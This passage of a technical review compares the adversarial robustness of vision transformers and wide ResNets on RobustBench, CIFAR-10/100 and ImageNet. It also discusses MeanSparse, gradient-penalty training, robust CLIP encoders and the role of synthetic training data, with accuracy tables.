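| RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

CIFAR-100 has small images like those in CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The apparent gain of one or two points becomes a loss in every row. On ImageNet, the listed MeanSparse versions also score below the networks they started from, by 0.6 points for Swin-L and 0.3 for ConvNeXt-L. MeanSparse offers little protection and no reason to prefer either family.

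Masked pretraining has so far made little difference among the top models on the ImageNet list. Under attack, MIMIR's Swin-L correctly classifies six more images than the Swin-L from Liu, Dong and colleagues, while its Swin-B correctly classifies 13 fewer than theirs (55.90% against 56.16%). Both gaps are well within the sampling error.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) replaces adversarial examples in training with a penalty on the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels of ordinary images, so that small changes to an image cannot alter the loss much. Researchers had long considered this method far inferior to adversarial training. The paper attributes that reputation to activation functions, because the penalty works well only with smooth ones. This agrees with the effect of GELU, a smooth activation, on ResNet-50 in the tests by Bai and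 colleagues. On RobustBench, a Swin-B trained with the penalty has 51.56% robust accuracy, 4.6 points less than the adversarially trained Swin-B. The explanation is not specific to transformers, since ConvNeXt also uses GELU.

### Robust CLIP encoders

Many systems that handle images and text rely on a CLIP image encoder, and several teams have made these encoders more robust through further adversarial training. Most of this work uses ViTs. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) concentrates on ViT-B/32 because previous studies did. Its method uses CLIP's loss to train on adversarial web images and their captions, whereas earlier methods used ImageNet and its labels. After training on 100,000 pairs, a ViT-B/16 averaged 56.07% clean accuracy and 33.62% accuracy under AutoAttack across 14 datasets. Using CLIP's loss on ImageNet did not help, so the gain seems to come from the web images and captions.

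That result is for a radius of 1/255, a quarter of the usual 4/255. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) tests image encoders up to the size of ViT-g/14 at 2/255, using only the two APGD attacks. Neither set of figures is comparable with the ImageNet ranking.

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) tests ConvNeXt and ViT CLIP encoders after ℓ∞ adversarial training on ImageNet, using them to judge which of two images looks more like a third. The robust encoders matched human choices better than the ordinary ones did, even on unaltered images. ConvNeXts often did better than ViTs, although earlier work on this task had tried only transformers. Judging similarity is a different task from classifying images under attack, but the result suggests that the field prefers ViT encoders partly out of habit.

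### CIFAR-10, where wide ResNets led

*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a ViT-L/2 with 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The model cuts the 32×32 images into patches of 2×2 pixels. The RobustBench leaderboard omits the paper's networks and still has a convolutional network, WideResNet-94-16, in first place with 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best transformer on the list, an XCiT-L12 from Debenedetti and colleagues, is 44th with 57.58%.

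ViT-L/2's reported lead of 3.9 points is over an older record of 71.07%. Its lead over WideResNet-94-16 is 1.3 points. ViT-L/2 also beat the best wide ResNets on CIFAR-100 (44.07% to 42.66%) and against ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 (86.06% to 84.97%).

Synthetic images made most of the difference. Wu and colleagues used 50 million pictures from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, that an earlier team had already used to train wide ResNets. With a ViT-B/2 they varied the share of synthetic pictures in the training data:

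| Synthetic share | Clean | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that ViTs are "data-hungry" and overfit small datasets. The 17-point gain supports this, but wide ResNets also benefit from more data. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-70-16 has a robust accuracy of 57.14% without extra data and 70.69% with the 50 million synthetic images. The XCiT-L12, which was trained without synthetic images, roughly matches the WideResNet trained without extra data. Much of the transformers' deficit on the leaderboard was therefore due to training on less data.

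Wu and colleagues also note that transformers, not wide ResNets, top the ranking on ImageNet, and they take this as a sign that transformers outperform convolutional networks once they have enough data. That argument is weakened by ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network that trails Swin-L by only one point.

Their figures allow a rough comparison at equal computation. A WideResNet-70-16 needs 38.8 billion operations per image and a ViT-B/2 needs 21.9 billion. For ViT-L/2, the estimates below rest on its training speed, which was about a third of ViT-B/2's:

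| Network | Epochs | Relative computation | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 1 | 70.69% |
| ViT-B/2 | 2,000 | 0.6 | 71.31% |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 1.7 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L/2 | 2,000 | about 1.8 | 72.17% |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | about 9 | 74.97% |

With similar training compute, the ViT leads this wide ResNet by perhaps one point. The rest of the record margin comes from much longer training, which might also have helped a wide ResNet. WideResNet-94-16 was trained on 300 million synthetic images, six times as many as the ViTs.

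The optimizer does not explain the ViT's lead. Wu and colleagues used Lion, a recent alternative to AdamW, but switching a WideResNet-28-10 from SGD to Lion barely changed its result (from 67.31% to 67.42%). The ViT-B/2 trained poorly with SGD, reaching only 75.06% accuracy without an attack. Mo and colleagues had preferred SGD on the same dataset, but their transformers started from pretrained weights.

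Swin may be poorly suited to tiny images, as Mo and colleagues suggested, but the new results show that a plain ViT can handle them if its patches are small enough. With 2×2-pixel patches, a 32×32 image yields 256 tokens, more than the 196 a ViT-B/16 gets from an ImageNet image. Small patches probably help, since PVTv2 gained eight points of ℓ∞ accuracy when Liu, Tang and colleagues reduced its patches from 4×4 pixels to a single pixel. Wu and colleagues did not vary the patch size, so it is unknown how much of their result depends on it.
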